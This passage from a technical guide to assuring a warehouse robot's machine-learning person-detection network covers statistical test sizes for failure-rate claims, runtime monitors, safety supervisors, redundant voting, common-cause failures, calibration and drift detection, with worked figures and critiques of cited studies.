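| Set random starting weights | An unlucky start | Poor results for rare postures | Train five times and compare |
| Calculate the loss | Every pixel counts equally | Small, kneeling people hardly affect training | Report the loss for people separately |
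| Save the chosen version | The script saves a different one | The robot runs an untested network | Compare file checksums |

Someone other than the developers should then run the final test. ISO/IEC refer to the independence rules in IEC 61508-1 and mention separate teams or organisations. For the robot, the testers should also keep the final test set where the developers cannot use it.

The software that calculates the results needs its own evidence that it works correctly. A scoring script might skip images for which the network returns no distance, which are probably the difficult ones. To qualify the script, the testers can give it 1,000 encounters with 20 known misses and require it to report exactly those 20.

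Libraries can cause similar discrepancies. In the verification competition, some tools submitted counterexamples whose outputs differed from those the organisers' software calculated for the same inputs. Kaulen and colleagues report that the organisers discarded the submitted outputs and recalculated them. The robot's final test should use the same library versions and processor type as the robot.

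Engineers often compress a network after training so that it runs faster. They may store numbers with fewer digits (quantisation), remove less important weights (pruning), or train a smaller network to imitate the original (distillation). Any of these can use up the safety margin. If the compressed network stores distances from 0 to 51 metres in 8 bits, each step is 0.2 metres. Rounding alone can then place a person 0.1 metres too far away, which is two thirds of the 0.15-metre margin.

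*Understanding Generalization, Robustness, and Interpretability in Low-Capacity Neural Networks* (2025) compares heat maps before and after removing 95% of the weights from a small digit classifier. The maps look very similar, and the paper concludes that the pruned network preserves the original's reasoning. This is weak evidence for a safety function, because a few similar maps don't show how the pruned network behaves on rare inputs. The robot's team should compress the network first, then run the final tests and proofs on the compressed version. It can also compare the two networks on each encounter and investigate every case in which only the original stops the robot.

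### Graded measures in Annex C

Annex C of TR 5469 lists robustness measures for three levels of requirement. It takes them mainly from a guideline by Japan's National Institute of Advanced Industrial Science and Technology. Each level includes the measures from the levels below.

| Level | Measures | What the less familiar ones involve |
|---|---|---|
| Low | Regularisation, cross-validation, randomised training, model size exploration | Regularisation discourages large weights. Model size exploration compares networks of different sizes. |
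| Middle | Adversarial training, smoothing, tests that generate or detect adversarial examples | Smoothing averages the output over many noisy copies of an image. |
| High | Evaluation of the maximum safe radius, formally checked robust training and smoothing | Formal checks prove that changes within a limit leave the decision unchanged. |

ISO/IEC suggest choosing a smaller network if it meets the other objectives, because large networks can be too sensitive to small changes. Smoothing by averaging over 100 noisy copies of the input means running the network 100 times for each decision, and the robot has only half a second to react.

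The levels set no thresholds, and most of the measures in the low row are ways of training, not conditions the result has to meet. ISO/IEC also do not relate the three levels to the safety integrity levels of IEC 61508, so the team has to justify its choice of level.

A stop that protects people presumably belongs at the high level, but ISO/IEC acknowledge that proofs are still hard to scale to large networks. If the team cannot complete a proof for the depth network, it can try a smaller network or a smaller region around each image. If it still has no proof, it has to record the measure as unmet and rely more on the back-up sensor.

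## How much testing a failure-rate claim needs

Once the robot's team has frozen and compressed its network, it runs the final test. It wants to claim that the network misses at most 1 encounter in 10,000, the limit that follows from the robot's tolerable risk. The size of the test depends on how much risk of a lucky result the team accepts, and on how closely the test resembles the warehouse. (All figures for the robot are illustrative.)

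A deterministic network can have a failure probability because what happens in the warehouse is random. Nobody knows who will step into the aisle next, or in what light, so nobody knows whether the network will get the next encounter wrong. Braband and Schäbe (2020), in *On Safety Assessment of Artificial Intelligence*, therefore propose that an AI model's errors should use up part of the system's allowance for random dangerous failures, although conventional software gets no share of it.

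### A test without failures

If a network misses a share p of all encounters, its chance of getting through n independent encounters without a miss is (1 − p)ⁿ. The team chooses n so that a network exactly at the limit would probably fail the test. For a confidence level C, the chance of passing must be no more than 1 − C, which gives

n = ln(1 − C) / ln(1 − p)

With p = 0.0001 and C = 95%, n is 29,956 encounters. For small p, n is about 3/p at 95% confidence and 4.6/p at 99%.

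The team can also plan a longer test that allows a few misses:

| Misses allowed | Encounters needed for 95% confidence | Chance of passing for a network that misses 1 in 50,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 30,000 | 55% |
| 1 | 47,400 | 75% |
| 2 | 63,000 | 87% |
| 3 | 77,500 | 93% |

The last column shows that a network with one fifth of the allowed failure rate would still fail the shortest test almost half the time.

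The team has to choose a row before testing starts. If it plans for 30,000 encounters, sees one miss and then adds 17,400 more, hoping to see no others, a network with a failure rate exactly at the limit gets two chances to pass. It passes 7.6% of the time instead of 5%, so the confidence is only about 92%.

### What the 95% refers to

A 95% confidence level means that a network whose failure rate is exactly at the limit would fail at least 95% of such tests. This is a property of the test, so passing it does not mean that a network has a 95% chance of meeting the limit.

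The difference can be large. In a group of 100 networks, 10 might miss 1 encounter in 100,000 and the other 90 might miss 1.1 in 10,000, slightly more than the limit allows. About 7.4 of the 10 good networks and 3.3 of the 90 bad ones would pass a test that requires 30,000 encounters without a miss. A network that passed would therefore have only a 69% chance of being good.

To give a probability for the claim itself, the team needs a prior, a distribution that describes what it believed about p before the test. The simplest is the uniform prior, which treats every value from 0 to 1 as equally likely. After n encounters with s misses, it becomes a Beta distribution with parameters s + 1 and n − s + 1. Herd and Burton (2024), in *Can you trust your ML metrics?*, use the same calculation for measured accuracy and recall. If there are no misses,

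P(p ≤ 0.0001) = 1 − (1 − 0.0001)ⁿ⁺¹

This reaches 95% at 29,955 encounters, one fewer than before, but that 95% is the probability that the claim is true only for somebody who accepts the prior. The uniform prior is strange because it gives even odds that the network misses more than half of all people. Another common default, the Jeffreys prior, puts more weight near 0 and 1 and reaches 95% after about 19,200 encounters. A safety case that uses the Bayesian version therefore has to state its prior and defend it.

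### Frames, encounters and people

The formulas count independent encounters, but camera data are full of repetition. The 30,000 encounters might produce 3 million frames, in groups of 100 that tend to fail together. Statisticians correct for this with the design effect,

D = 1 + (m − 1)r

where m is the size of each group and r is the correlation between failures in the same group. With m = 100 and r = 0.9, D is 90.1, so the 3 million frames are worth about 33,000 independent ones. A team that put 3 million into the failure-free formula would claim a miss rate of 1 in a million, when its data support about 1 in 11,000.

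Encounters with the same worker can also repeat one another. Suppose 1 worker in 100 is difficult for the network, which misses that worker in 1 of every 100 encounters and never misses anyone else. Its overall miss rate is exactly 1 in 10,000. If the team films only 40 people, the minimum in the data criterion, there is a 67% chance that none of them is difficult, and then no amount of filming those 40 will produce a miss.

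The correlation between two encounters with the same worker is only about 0.01 here, but with 750 encounters per worker, the design effect is about 8.5, so the 30,000 encounters are equivalent to about 3,500 independent ones. The team would need about 300 workers to have a 95% chance of including at least one difficult person. It gains much more from recruiting new people than from filming the same people for longer.

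A test without misses gives no information about r, because there are no failures to compare. The team has to estimate r from a more common event, such as distance errors above 0.1 metres, and assume that misses cluster similarly.

### The mix of situations

The operational profile describes how often each kind of situation occurs in real use. If situation i makes up a share wᵢ of encounters and the network misses a share pᵢ of them, the overall miss rate is

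p = w₁p₁ + w₂p₂ + …

Suppose 95% of encounters are ordinary, with a miss rate of 0.00005, and 5% happen in low light, with a miss rate of 0.001. The overall miss rate is 0.0000475 + 0.00005 = 0.0000975, which just meets the limit. If the low-light share rises to 10% in December, the overall rate becomes 0.000045 + 0.0001 = 0.000145, and the same network fails. It fails once the low-light share exceeds about 5.3%, so the safety case depends on a figure that the weather or a broken lamp could change.

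A single test of 30,000 encounters does not protect the team against this. If the test follows the profile, it includes about 1,500 low-light encounters, and even if the network misses none of them, that supports a low-light rate of only 1 in 500. To support each of the two rates with 95% confidence, the team needs about 60,000 ordinary encounters and 3,000 in low light, all without a miss. It can then recalculate the overall rate whenever the mix changes. Alternatively, it can require the network to meet 1 in 10,000 in low light as well as in ordinary light. The mix would no longer matter, but the low-light test alone would need 30,000 encounters.

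### Failures too rare to test for

Testing is feasible at a limit of 1 in 10,000, because the fleet has about 100,000 encounters a year and would produce the 30,000 needed in less than four months. But under less favourable assumptions about the back-up, the encounter rate and the bumpers, the limit was 1 in 10 million. The fleet would need 300 years to collect the 30 million encounters required, and the count would start again whenever the team retrained the network.

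The problem is even harder in aviation, where an engineer may have to show that a system fails at most once in a billion hours. Showing this by testing alone takes about 3 billion hours without a failure, or 340,000 years for a single unit. In *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*, Littlewood and Strigini (1993) examined the other available kinds of evidence: models of how reliability grows as developers remove faults, models of the system's structure, and arguments from good engineering practice. They concluded that combining these with testing lets an engineer justify a higher level of reliability, but still not one failure in a billion hours.

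Ricky Butler and George Finelli of NASA reached a similar conclusion at about the same time. They added that running several independently written programs does not avoid the problem, because nobody can show by experiment that such programs fail independently at these rates.

According to *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*, IEC 61508 highly recommends probabilistic testing for validating software at its highest integrity level, but also states that the technique can hardly demonstrate ultra-high reliability. Braband and Schäbe cite a requirement of 300 million failure-free hours of service for the highest level and 3 million for the lowest, and report that these totals are hard to reach in practice. They conclude that assessors have to analyse the model itself.

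### Getting more from each test

One reply is to use what experts already know. *Toward a Formalism for Conservative Claims about the Dependability of Software-Based Systems* (Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2011) covers the case where an expert can state a failure probability and a degree of confidence in it, but not a full prior. Conservative Bayesian inference fills in the rest of the prior with the most pessimistic assumptions that fit the expert's statement.

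The robot's experts might be 80% sure, from the training records and earlier versions, that the network misses at most 1 encounter in 100,000. In the worst case, there is an 80% chance that the rate is exactly 1 in 100,000 and a 20% chance that it is just above 1 in 10,000. (A much worse network would be less of a concern, because the test would soon expose it.) After n encounters without a miss, the probability that the network meets its limit is at least

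0.8 × (1 − 0.00001)ⁿ / (0.8 × (1 − 0.00001)ⁿ + 0.2 × (1 − 0.0001)ⁿ)

This reaches 95% at about 17,300 encounters. If the experts are only 50% sure, it takes about 32,700. The saving depends entirely on the experts' 80% confidence, so they need good reasons for it, and those reasons must not include the final test. For a limit of 1 in 10 million and similarly confident experts, the method would shorten 300 years of testing to about 170.

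Importance sampling concentrates testing where the team expects failures. The team could stage half of its 30,000 encounters in low light, although these make up only 5% in service, and weight the misses to correct for the difference. Each low-light miss then counts as 0.05 / 0.5 = 0.1 of a miss, and each other miss as 0.95 / 0.5 = 1.9. At a low-light miss rate of 0.001, the team can expect 15 low-light misses instead of 1.5, so it can estimate that rate much more precisely. But the number of other encounters falls from 28,500 to 15,000, which makes it harder to find a weakness the team does not suspect, such as missing kneeling people in good light.

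Multilevel splitting requires less advance knowledge, but it needs a way to produce new inputs with little computation. To estimate the chance of a one-in-a-million distance error, a program generates variations of an image and keeps the 10% with the largest errors. It then generates new variations from those and repeats the selection. After six rounds, the errors that remain are large enough to have an estimated probability of 0.1⁶, or one in a million. With 1,000 variations per round, this takes about 6,000 runs of the network, while simple random sampling would take several million. The result applies only to the kinds of variation the program can generate.

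### Combining robustness with the operational profile

Dong, Huang and colleagues (2021), in *Reliability Assessment and Safety Arguments for Machine Learning Components in System Assurance*, use multilevel splitting within a larger model. An earlier version of it, by Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2021), in *Assessing the Reliability of Deep Learning Classifiers Through Robustness Evaluation*, starts from the objection that ordinary accuracy testing needs very large samples to support a claim of high reliability. The model adds many artificial tests around each real example, in four steps:

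1. Divide all possible inputs into cells so small that every input in a cell has the same correct answer.
2. Estimate from operational data how often an input falls into each cell.
3. Sample inputs within each cell and measure the share that the network gets wrong.
4. Multiply each cell's error rate by its frequency and add up the results.

This is the same weighted sum as in the lighting example, but over thousands of cells instead of two situations. Dong and colleagues first tried it on three sets of points in a square, which a network had to classify. One set came from a Siemens Mobility challenge, in which the points might represent red and green traffic lights. For that set, they divided the square into 250 × 250 cells.

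| Data | Error on test data | Average over cells, unweighted | Estimate weighted by frequency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Siemens challenge | 1.80% | 0.30% | 0.49% |
| Sparse synthetic data | 8.00% | 0.80% | 0.83% |
| Dense synthetic data | 0.79% | 0.47% | 0.52% |

For the Siemens data, weighting raises the estimate because the network makes most of its errors near the boundary between the classes, where points are also most common. This is a good reason to use the operational profile.

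However, the weighted estimate is only about a quarter of the error on the test data, and about a tenth for the sparse data. Dong and colleagues attribute the low cell averages to the network's robustness. But if the test points follow the operational profile, the test error is also an estimate of the failure rate, and a safety case would have to explain why the model's estimate is so much lower. One possible reason is that the model takes the network's own majority answer as correct in cells that contain no data, so a network that is wrong throughout such a cell is counted as making no errors there.

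The published upper bounds also need checking. For the Siemens data, the printed 97.5% bound is 0.4899%, barely above the estimate. The paper's formula adds 1.96 standard deviations to the estimate, which gives about 0.88% with the printed variance of 0.000004. The printed bound is correct only if the column labelled as variance holds standard deviations.

Images have far too many possible cells, so Dong and colleagues compress each image into a few numbers, estimate the frequencies in that compressed form, and test a random sample of small regions around real images. They applied this method to a simulated underwater vehicle that has to recognise six objects, including a pipe and a docking cage, and compressed each 256 × 256-pixel image to 8 numbers. Adversarial training lowered the estimated failure rate. On a physical ground robot that reads five traffic signs, adversarial training reduced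 average precision from 0.98 to about 0.81, and Dong and colleagues warn that this loss can outweigh the gain in robustness.

The model rests on seven assumptions, including that the data follow the operational profile, that inputs are spread evenly within each cell, and that the estimates for different cells are independent. Dong and colleagues concede that independence is hard to justify, but doubt that any equally rigorous model makes weaker assumptions.

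For the warehouse robot, images of a worker at 1.49 metres and at 1.51 metres are almost identical, but only the first requires a stop. No cell size guarantees that all images in a cell near that boundary have the same correct answer, so the team would have to leave a band of distances out of the model and test that band separately.

### When the evidence itself is uncertain

All these calculations treat each test result as correct. In *Uncertainty-Aware Evaluation of Quantitative ML Safety Requirements*, Burton, Herd and Zacchi (2024) argue that it is often unclear how a metric relates to a safety requirement, what target value would show that the requirement is met, and how much confidence the result deserves. Their method describes the network's properties and the evidence for them in subjective logic, which divides an opinion into belief, disbelief and uncertainty, with values that add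 up to 1. Combining the opinions shows how much confidence the evidence supports.

The companion paper by Herd and Burton gives the basic conversion from test results to belief, disbelief and uncertainty. After a successes and b failures, belief is a / (a + b + 2), disbelief is b / (a + b + 2), and uncertainty is 2 / (a + b + 2). They then move some of the belief and disbelief into uncertainty to account for doubt about the evidence. Their example is a network that recognises traffic signs. Fraunhofer, the German research organisation where they did the work, reports that the network's measured recall of 98% falls to a conservative 96% after allowing for sample size, and to about 95% when the calculation also includes how well the network's stated confidence matches its actual accuracy.

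A correction of three percentage points is small for a recall of 98%, but the robot's target is far stricter. After 30,000 encounters without a miss, uncertainty is 0.00007. If the reviewers have only 99% trust in the labels, uncertainty rises to about 0.01, a hundred times the permitted miss rate. Splitting that uncertainty evenly between success and failure gives an expected miss rate of about 1 in 200. Improving the labels would then strengthen the claim more than doubling the number of test encounters.

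*CUBICS* (Herd, Kelly and Trapp, 2026) later applied subjective logic to individual situations. It divides the operating conditions by factors such as weather and time of day, keeps an opinion for each combination, and weights the opinions by how often each combination occurs. If it is unclear whether an image shows rain, the result for that image counts partly towards rain and partly towards no rain.

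Herd and colleagues tested a detector on a public set of driving images. It found 16,101 people and missed 8,549, a recall of 65%. In fog at dawn or dusk, it found only 5 of 22 people. The overall recall doesn't show this poor result or how little evidence there is for it. Combining separate estimates for each situation gave the same overall recall, but with about 21 times as much uncertainty as pooling all the results. They warn that failures may still cluster within a situation, for example among people in dark clothing at night.

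Dividing the situations more finely would separate those cases but leave less evidence for each. The robot has 4,096 combinations of conditions, so 30,000 encounters provide about seven per combination. With a uniform prior for each combination, seven encounters without a miss give an expected miss rate of about 11%. The weighted total is therefore also about 11%, even though the network has not missed anyone. Herd and colleagues suggest hierarchical models, which could use evidence from one situation to estimate the miss rate in similar ones. The team would then have to justify treating the situations as similar, for instance by showing that a result for dark overalls in good light is relevant to dark overalls in dim light.

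## Acceptance criteria for monitors, back-ups and drift in operation

The limit of 1 miss in 10,000 encounters assumes that a back-up catches 99 of every 100 people the network misses. If the back-up caught nobody, the network would have to be a hundred times better, so the back-up needs acceptance criteria as strict as the network's own. ISO/IEC consider an architecture that tolerates failures preferable to improving the AI alone, and clause 10.2 of TR 5469 describes three. A developer can use one or combine them. (All figures for the robot are illustrative.)

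### A monitor that switches to a back-up

In the first architecture, a monitor watches the AI component and hands control to a back-up when something looks wrong. It can check the input, the network's internal values or the output. An input check might flag an image darker than any in the training data, and an output check might flag a worker whose reported distance jumps from 2 metres to 5.5 metres between two images taken a tenth of a second apart. The back-up is a conventional controller or a simple safe action, such as cutting the power. In the robot's case, the back-up only has to stop it.

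A monitor with a back-up fails if the wrong output looks plausible, if the monitor reacts too late, or if the back-up does not work. Both parts have to succeed, so a monitor that detects 99.5% of the misses and a back-up that works 99.5% of the time together handle only about 99% of them.

Monitoring is much easier when engineers can list every input. *On the Applicability of Safety Nets* (2026) describes a network for aircraft collision avoidance, with a lookup table for the inputs that the network does not cover and a check module that chooses between the network and the table. In one of the two systems tested, the network covered 99.65% of inputs on average. The software rounds each flight situation to the nearest listed input before the check. Nobody can list all the images a warehouse camera might produce, so the robot's monitor has to estimate when the network is wrong.

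### A supervisor that limits the output

A supervisor lets the AI component choose freely within a safe range. It takes in the proposed command and the machine's current state, checks whether the result would stay within the range, and replaces the command if it would not. For the robot, the check could be

h = d − (0.5v + v² / 3.8)

where d is the distance to the nearest person in metres and v is the speed in metres per second. The term 0.5v is the distance covered in half a second of processing, and v²/3.8 is the braking distance. At 1.5 metres per second with a person 2 metres away, h is 0.66 metres, so the robot may continue. As h approaches zero, the supervisor applies the brakes whatever the AI component proposes.

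A simple cap on the speed command would not achieve the same thing, because a moving robot does not respond instantly. ISO/IEC therefore suggest control theory methods that define a safe set of states, not just safe commands. They also warn against limits so tight that the AI component merely imitates the limiter. For example, if a supervisor held the robot to 0.3 metres per second everywhere, the depth network would contribute little.

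The supervisor depends on an accurate value for d. If d comes from the depth network, and the network puts a worker at 6 metres when she is at 2, h is 4.66 metres and the robot keeps driving. The supervisor therefore needs to get d from another sensor.

### Several models and a vote

The third architecture runs several models on the same or different inputs and combines their answers with a voting rule. Egawa and Mariani present it as the option when no back-up or safe limits exist, but the published report dropped that restriction.

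Safety engineers describe voting as M out of N, which *Average probability of a dangerous failure on demand* (2015) defines as a system that performs its function if at least M of its N channels work. Suppose each network misses 1 person in 1,000 and raises a false alarm in 1 of 100 empty scenes:

| Robot stops if | People missed, errors independent | People missed, 1 in 10 misses common to all networks | False alarms, independent |
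|---|---|---|---|
| Either of two networks sees a person | 1 in 1,000,000 | 1 in 9,900 | 1 in 50 |
| Both of two networks see a person | 1 in 500 | 1 in 530 | 1 in 10,000 |
| Two of three networks see a person | 1 in 330,000 | 1 in 9,800 | 1 in 3,400 |

Two networks that each have a miss rate of 1 in 1,000 can together reach 1 in a million if their errors are independent. But if a tenth of the misses are common to all the networks, no voting rule can reduce the rate much below 1 in 10,000.

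*Towards Identifying and closing Gaps in Assurance of autonomous Road vehicleS* (2020) points out that whether channels fail identically also matters. If one network puts the worker at 6 metres and the other at 3, their disagreement can trigger a stop, but if both wrongly put her at 6 metres, the vote looks like confirmation.

### What a monitor has to achieve

*Unifying Evaluation of Machine Learning Safety Monitors* (2022) proposes three measures: the safety a monitor adds, the hazard that remains, and the loss of availability. For the robot, these become the share of dangerous misses the monitor catches, the share it doesn't catch, and the number of unnecessary stops. The team also has to set a limit for reaction time.

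The share of failures that a monitor catches is hard to measure because the estimate needs many failures. In *Taming Silent Failures* (2025), a pedestrian detector failed without any internal warning in 31 of 100 runs, and the monitor caught 29 of these failures, or 94%. At 95% confidence, this result supports only a true rate of at least about 81%. To support 99% at the same confidence, the robot's team needs to see the monitor catch all of 299 misses by the network. A fleet with 100,000 encounters a year and a network that misses as often as its limit allows would take 30 years to produce that many.

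The team therefore has to provoke misses, for instance with dim lamps and dirty lenses, and show that they resemble the misses in service. *Closing the Loop on Runtime Monitors with Fallback-Safe MPC* (2023) gives a bound that shows how much this matters:

P(monitor overlooks a fault) ≤ δ + 1/(n + 1) + TV

Here δ is the designer's target rate, n is the size of the calibration set, and TV measures how far the faults in service differ from those used for calibration (0 for no difference, 1 for no overlap). With δ = 0.005 and n = 299, the bound is 0.8% when TV is 0 and 5.8% when TV is 0.05.

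False alarms need a limit too, since workers may switch off a robot that keeps stopping unnecessarily. *Taming Silent Failures* reports that its monitor raised no false alarms in 100 normal runs, and concludes with 95% confidence that the true rate is at most 3.6%. At 200 encounters a day, a 3.6% rate would still cause about seven unnecessary stops. A monitor that checks every image needs a much lower rate per image, because at ten images a second, a false alarm on 1 in 1,000 images would cause 36 stops an hour.

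Engineers can suppress most false alarms by requiring three suspicious images in a row. But waiting for the third takes another 0.2 seconds, in which the robot travels 0.3 metres, twice its error margin of 0.15 metres. Engineers therefore have to set the limits for false alarms and reaction time together. *Drive the Thoughts* (2026) compares its monitors' response times with the monitored driving model's rate of ten plans a second. For the robot, a suitable criterion is that the monitor finishes within the half second already allowed for in the stopping distance.

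### Inputs unlike the training data

Out-of-distribution detection identifies inputs that differ substantially from the training data. An unusual input is only a warning sign, because a network can still produce the correct output for it, and errors also occur on ordinary inputs.

Dario, Chenevier and colleagues (2026), in *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning*, tested three kinds of monitor on a network that finds runways in landing images. One checks whether the aircraft's position and attitude lie within the operational design domain, the conditions in which the system is meant to work. Another flags images with unusual brightness, saturation, entropy or number of edges. The last compares the network's internal values with those from correct detections in training. The network was wrong on 20% of 2,212 test images. The following shares come from the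 published results:

| Monitor | Errors caught | All images rejected |
|---|---|---|
| Operating conditions | 23% | 21% |
| Image properties | 20% | 19% |
| Internal values | 20% | 11% |
| All three | 48% | 41% |

The combined monitors do only slightly better than chance, since rejecting 41% of the images at random would catch about 41% of the errors. The first two monitors are barely better than chance on their own. Only the internal-values monitor rejects images the component gets wrong at about twice the rate of images overall. Dario and colleagues conclude that availability remains too low for safety-critical use.

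On deliberately damaged images, the monitors' ranking reversed. With the strongest noise, the network was wrong on 82% of images. The image-properties monitor rejected every image, while the internal-values monitor caught 6% of the errors. But with a medium level of one kind of blur, the image-properties monitor caught 16% of the errors.

For the robot, the criterion might therefore require the monitor to catch at least 95% of dangerous misses under each of dust, glare, blur and low light. It should also cover at least one disturbance that the team did not use to tune the monitor.

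### Calibration and uncertainty wrappers

A monitor can also use the network's own confidence, provided that the network is calibrated, meaning that among all outputs to which it gives confidence δ, a share δ is correct. If it is 99% confident about each of 10,000 images, about 100 of those outputs should be wrong. If 300 are wrong, it is overconfident. According to *Epistemic Deep Learning* (2025), neural networks are typically uncalibrated. *Evaluating Uncertainty Calibration in Probabilistic Time Series Foundation Models* (2026) notes that an accurate forecasting model can still give misleading uncertainty estimates.

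Calibration alone does not make confidence useful. A network that is wrong on 2% of images and reports 98% confidence every time is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence cannot be used to tell dangerous images from safe ones.

*Timeseries-aware Uncertainty Wrappers for Uncertainty Quantification of Information-Fusion-Enhanced AI Models* (2023) therefore splits the Brier score, the mean squared difference between a stated probability and what happened, into three parts:

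Brier score = variance − resolution + unreliability

Variance depends only on the overall error rate. Resolution measures how well the estimates separate easy cases from difficult ones, and unreliability measures poor calibration. Suppose the network is wrong on 11% of dim images, a tenth of the total, and on 1% of the others. Reporting these two rates instead of 2% for every image improves the score only from 0.0196 to 0.0187, but the robot can use them to decide when to slow down. For safety, the team should also limit unreliability due to overconfidence, since underconfidence only causes unnecessary stops.

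An uncertainty wrapper produces such estimates from outside the network. As *A Study on Mitigating Hard Boundaries of Decision-Tree-based Uncertainty Estimates* (2022) explains, the wrapper combines a model of how input quality affects errors with a model of whether the input is within the intended scope. It then gives an upper bound, at a chosen confidence level, on the probability that the network's output is wrong. If the network made 3 errors on 600 test images with similar light and blur, the observed error rate is 0.5%, but the upper bound at 95% confidence is 1.3%.

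Wrappers that sort images into groups with a decision tree can give very different estimates on either side of a boundary, for example at 49 and 51 lux. To support an error rate of 1 in 10,000, they would also need about 30,000 independent, error-free images in every group. The robot could use a wrapper to decide when to slow down, but the wrapper's estimates would not show that the network meets its target.

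### When darkness blinds both

The probability that nothing stops the robot is

P(network misses) × P(back-up fails, given that the network misses)

So far we have taken the second factor to be 1 in 100. If it is really 1 in 10, uncaught misses occur at ten times the tolerable rate. To bring them back down to that rate, the network may miss at most 1 encounter in 100,000. Testing whether it meets this limit takes about 300,000 encounters without a miss, or three years of the fleet's work.

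A fairly rare condition can cause this. Suppose the back-up is a second camera with a conventional motion detector that fails in 1 of 100 encounters in normal light and in every encounter in darkness. If 1 in 11 of the network's misses happens in darkness, the back-up fails in 1/11 + (10/11 × 0.01) = 0.1 of all the misses. But if only 1 in 1,000 encounters happens in darkness, a test of the back-up alone would show a failure rate of 1.1% instead of 1%, a difference hardly anyone would notice.

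The diversity criteria for the robot follow from this calculation:

- The back-up fails in at most 1 of 100 network misses, measured on misses and not on ordinary encounters.
- For each cause of network misses, the team multiplies its share of those misses by the back-up's failure rate under that cause. The total is at most 0.01.
- No single condition or fault in the hazard analysis disables both devices, unless a separate check detects it and stops the robot.

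If other causes use half of the 0.01, only 0.005 is left for darkness. Since darkness accounts for 1 in 11 misses, the back-up may fail in at most 5.5% of those misses. A back-up that supplies its own light, such as a laser scanner, might achieve this. Otherwise, a light sensor can keep the robot out of dark aisles.

A general redundancy score may be high even when a system exceeds its failure limit. *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* (2026) defines redundancy effectiveness as the reliability gain that voting achieves, divided by the gain expected if failures were independent. With independent failures, the robot's misses would fall from 100 to 1 per million encounters, but they actually fall to 10. Its redundancy effectiveness is therefore 91%, although its miss rate is ten times the limit.

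### Why a second training run is seldom enough

The easiest way to add redundancy is to train the same network again from different random starting weights. Both networks learn from the same images and labels, so a posture missing from the data is missing from the training of both. Both also receive their images through the same lens. *The Illusion of Independent Quorums* (2026) makes the general point that diversity does not prevent a common failure when every participant receives the same faulty evidence.

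Some inputs are hard for every design. *The Honest Quorum Problem* (2026) cites Knight and Leveson's experiment, in which separately written versions of a program failed together. ISO/IEC describes independently trained models as unlikely to make errors on the same test cases, but experiments with image networks do not support assuming this. *Does Redundancy in AI Perception Systems Help* (2021) found the failures of two networks too strongly correlated to treat as independent. Training the networks to fail on different inputs slightly lowered their average accuracy.

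*Reliability Characterization for N-version Object Detection* (Nagao and Machida, 2026) measured how often pairs of object detectors were wrong about the same objects, using seven detectors and 2,000 images from a driving simulator. Two versions from the same family, YOLOv8n and YOLOv11n, were both wrong about 14.5% of objects. Their individual error rates average about 19%, so if their errors were independent, both would be wrong about at most 3.6% of objects. FCOS and SSD, which have different architectures, had the fewest shared errors. They were both wrong about 7.1% of objects, 1.8 times the rate expected if their errors were independent. Using different designs reduces shared errors, but the team has to measure by how much.

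More inputs can make the combined result worse. When Nagao and Machida added four cameras beside the central one, at least one view was correct for 90% of objects, up from 81% with the central camera alone. But average precision fell from 0.52 to between 0.31 and 0.39, depending on the voting rule. Part of the fall comes from scoring every camera on what the central one could see.

ISO/IEC list other sources of diversity: separate teams, labelling rules, problem formulations, training data, hardware, sensing, self-checks and AI technologies. For the robot, different sensing seems the most valuable, because nothing else on the list could prevent darkness from blinding both devices. A different supplier is weak evidence of diversity on its own. According to *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026), language models from different providers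 choose the same wrong answers more often than chance would predict.

ISO/IEC also suggest using simulation to show that redundant networks have no common-cause failures. A simulator can only reveal causes that somebody has modelled, so it should supplement the provoked misses.

### CUBICS: performance by situation

CUBICS, which Herd and colleagues published in August 2026, is a method for collecting evidence about each situation separately once the robot is in operation. The component can run in shadow mode, where it processes real inputs but nothing acts on its outputs, or inside a safety envelope that contains its errors. Each result counts as a success or a failure.

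Each situation has a contract that links an assumption about the current conditions to a performance guarantee. A miss recorded when the system estimates an 80% probability that it is raining counts as 0.8 of a failure in rain and 0.2 of a failure in dry weather.

Herd and colleagues first simulated 5,000 operating cycles in eight situations with known failure rates. The estimates converged on those rates but remained more uncertain for rare situations. The simulation used a fixed failure rate for each situation and always identified the situation correctly, so the result confirms that the calculation works when its assumptions hold.

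On real driving images, the detector's expected detection rate for people was 65% on clear days and 58% on rainy nights. In fog, it found 5 of 22 people. Herd and colleagues place fog among the situations where performance appears adequate but needs more testing, which is too generous. If detections were independent, a detector with a true rate of 65% would find 5 or fewer of 22 people less than once in 10,000 such samples. More data would make the estimate more precise, but these 22 people are enough to justify keeping the system out of fog.

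Changing the prior moved the fog estimate between 22% and 28% but hardly affected the clear-day estimate. Mislabelling clear-day results as fog made the fog estimate too optimistic. The robot's team would have the same problem if a faulty light sensor recorded dark aisles as bright.

All of this evidence comes from simulation and an existing image collection, not from a system in service. CUBICS also gives old results the same weight as new ones. Suppose the network misses 5 people in 100,000 encounters, then 5 more in the next 10,000 after several lamps fail. The combined rate is 1 in 11,000, which meets the limit, but the recent rate is 1 in 2,000. Counting only recent encounters would reveal the change, but each estimate would be based on fewer encounters. Herd and colleagues leave ways of discounting old results to future work.

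### Data drift and concept drift

Data drift occurs when the inputs in service move away from those used in training, for example because of dark winter jackets or a new camera with different exposure. Concept drift occurs when the relationship between the input and the right answer changes.

ISO/IEC defines concept drift as accompanied by a change in the inputs, but the inputs stay the same in its own example, where a model determines how close a worker may come to a machine and somebody then increases the machine's speed. The example is a better guide than the definition. If the warehouse raises its robot's speed from 1.5 to 2 metres per second, the stopping distance grows from about 1.35 to 2.05 metres. The robot must then stop for a person 1.8 metres away, which it didn't need to do before, although the image is identical.

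Concept drift can also affect the depth network. If a technician fits a lens with a 10% shorter focal length, people appear 10% smaller. A network that relies on apparent size would place a person at 1.5 metres about 0.17 metres too far away, which is more than the whole error margin. The images would still look like an ordinary warehouse, so an input monitor might not detect the change. The team therefore has to compare the network's estimates with known distances.

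### What to watch, and when to act

ISO/IEC recommend drift detection that can distinguish drift from noise, but they set no limits. The robot's team might choose these:

| What to watch | Limit | Action |
|---|---|---|
| Light level in an aisle | Below the lowest level tested | Robot does not enter |
| Images flagged by the input monitor | 2% in a shift, against 0.5% in tests | Halve the speed and inspect the cameras |
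| Distances to fixed markers on the racks | Any marker placed more than 0.05 metres too far away | Take the robot out of service and recalibrate |
| Encounters in low light | 5.3% in a month, the most the overall miss rate allows | Restore the lighting or reduce the speed |
| Stops that only the back-up triggered | 4 in a month or 17 in a year, across the fleet | Halve the speed and look for the cause |
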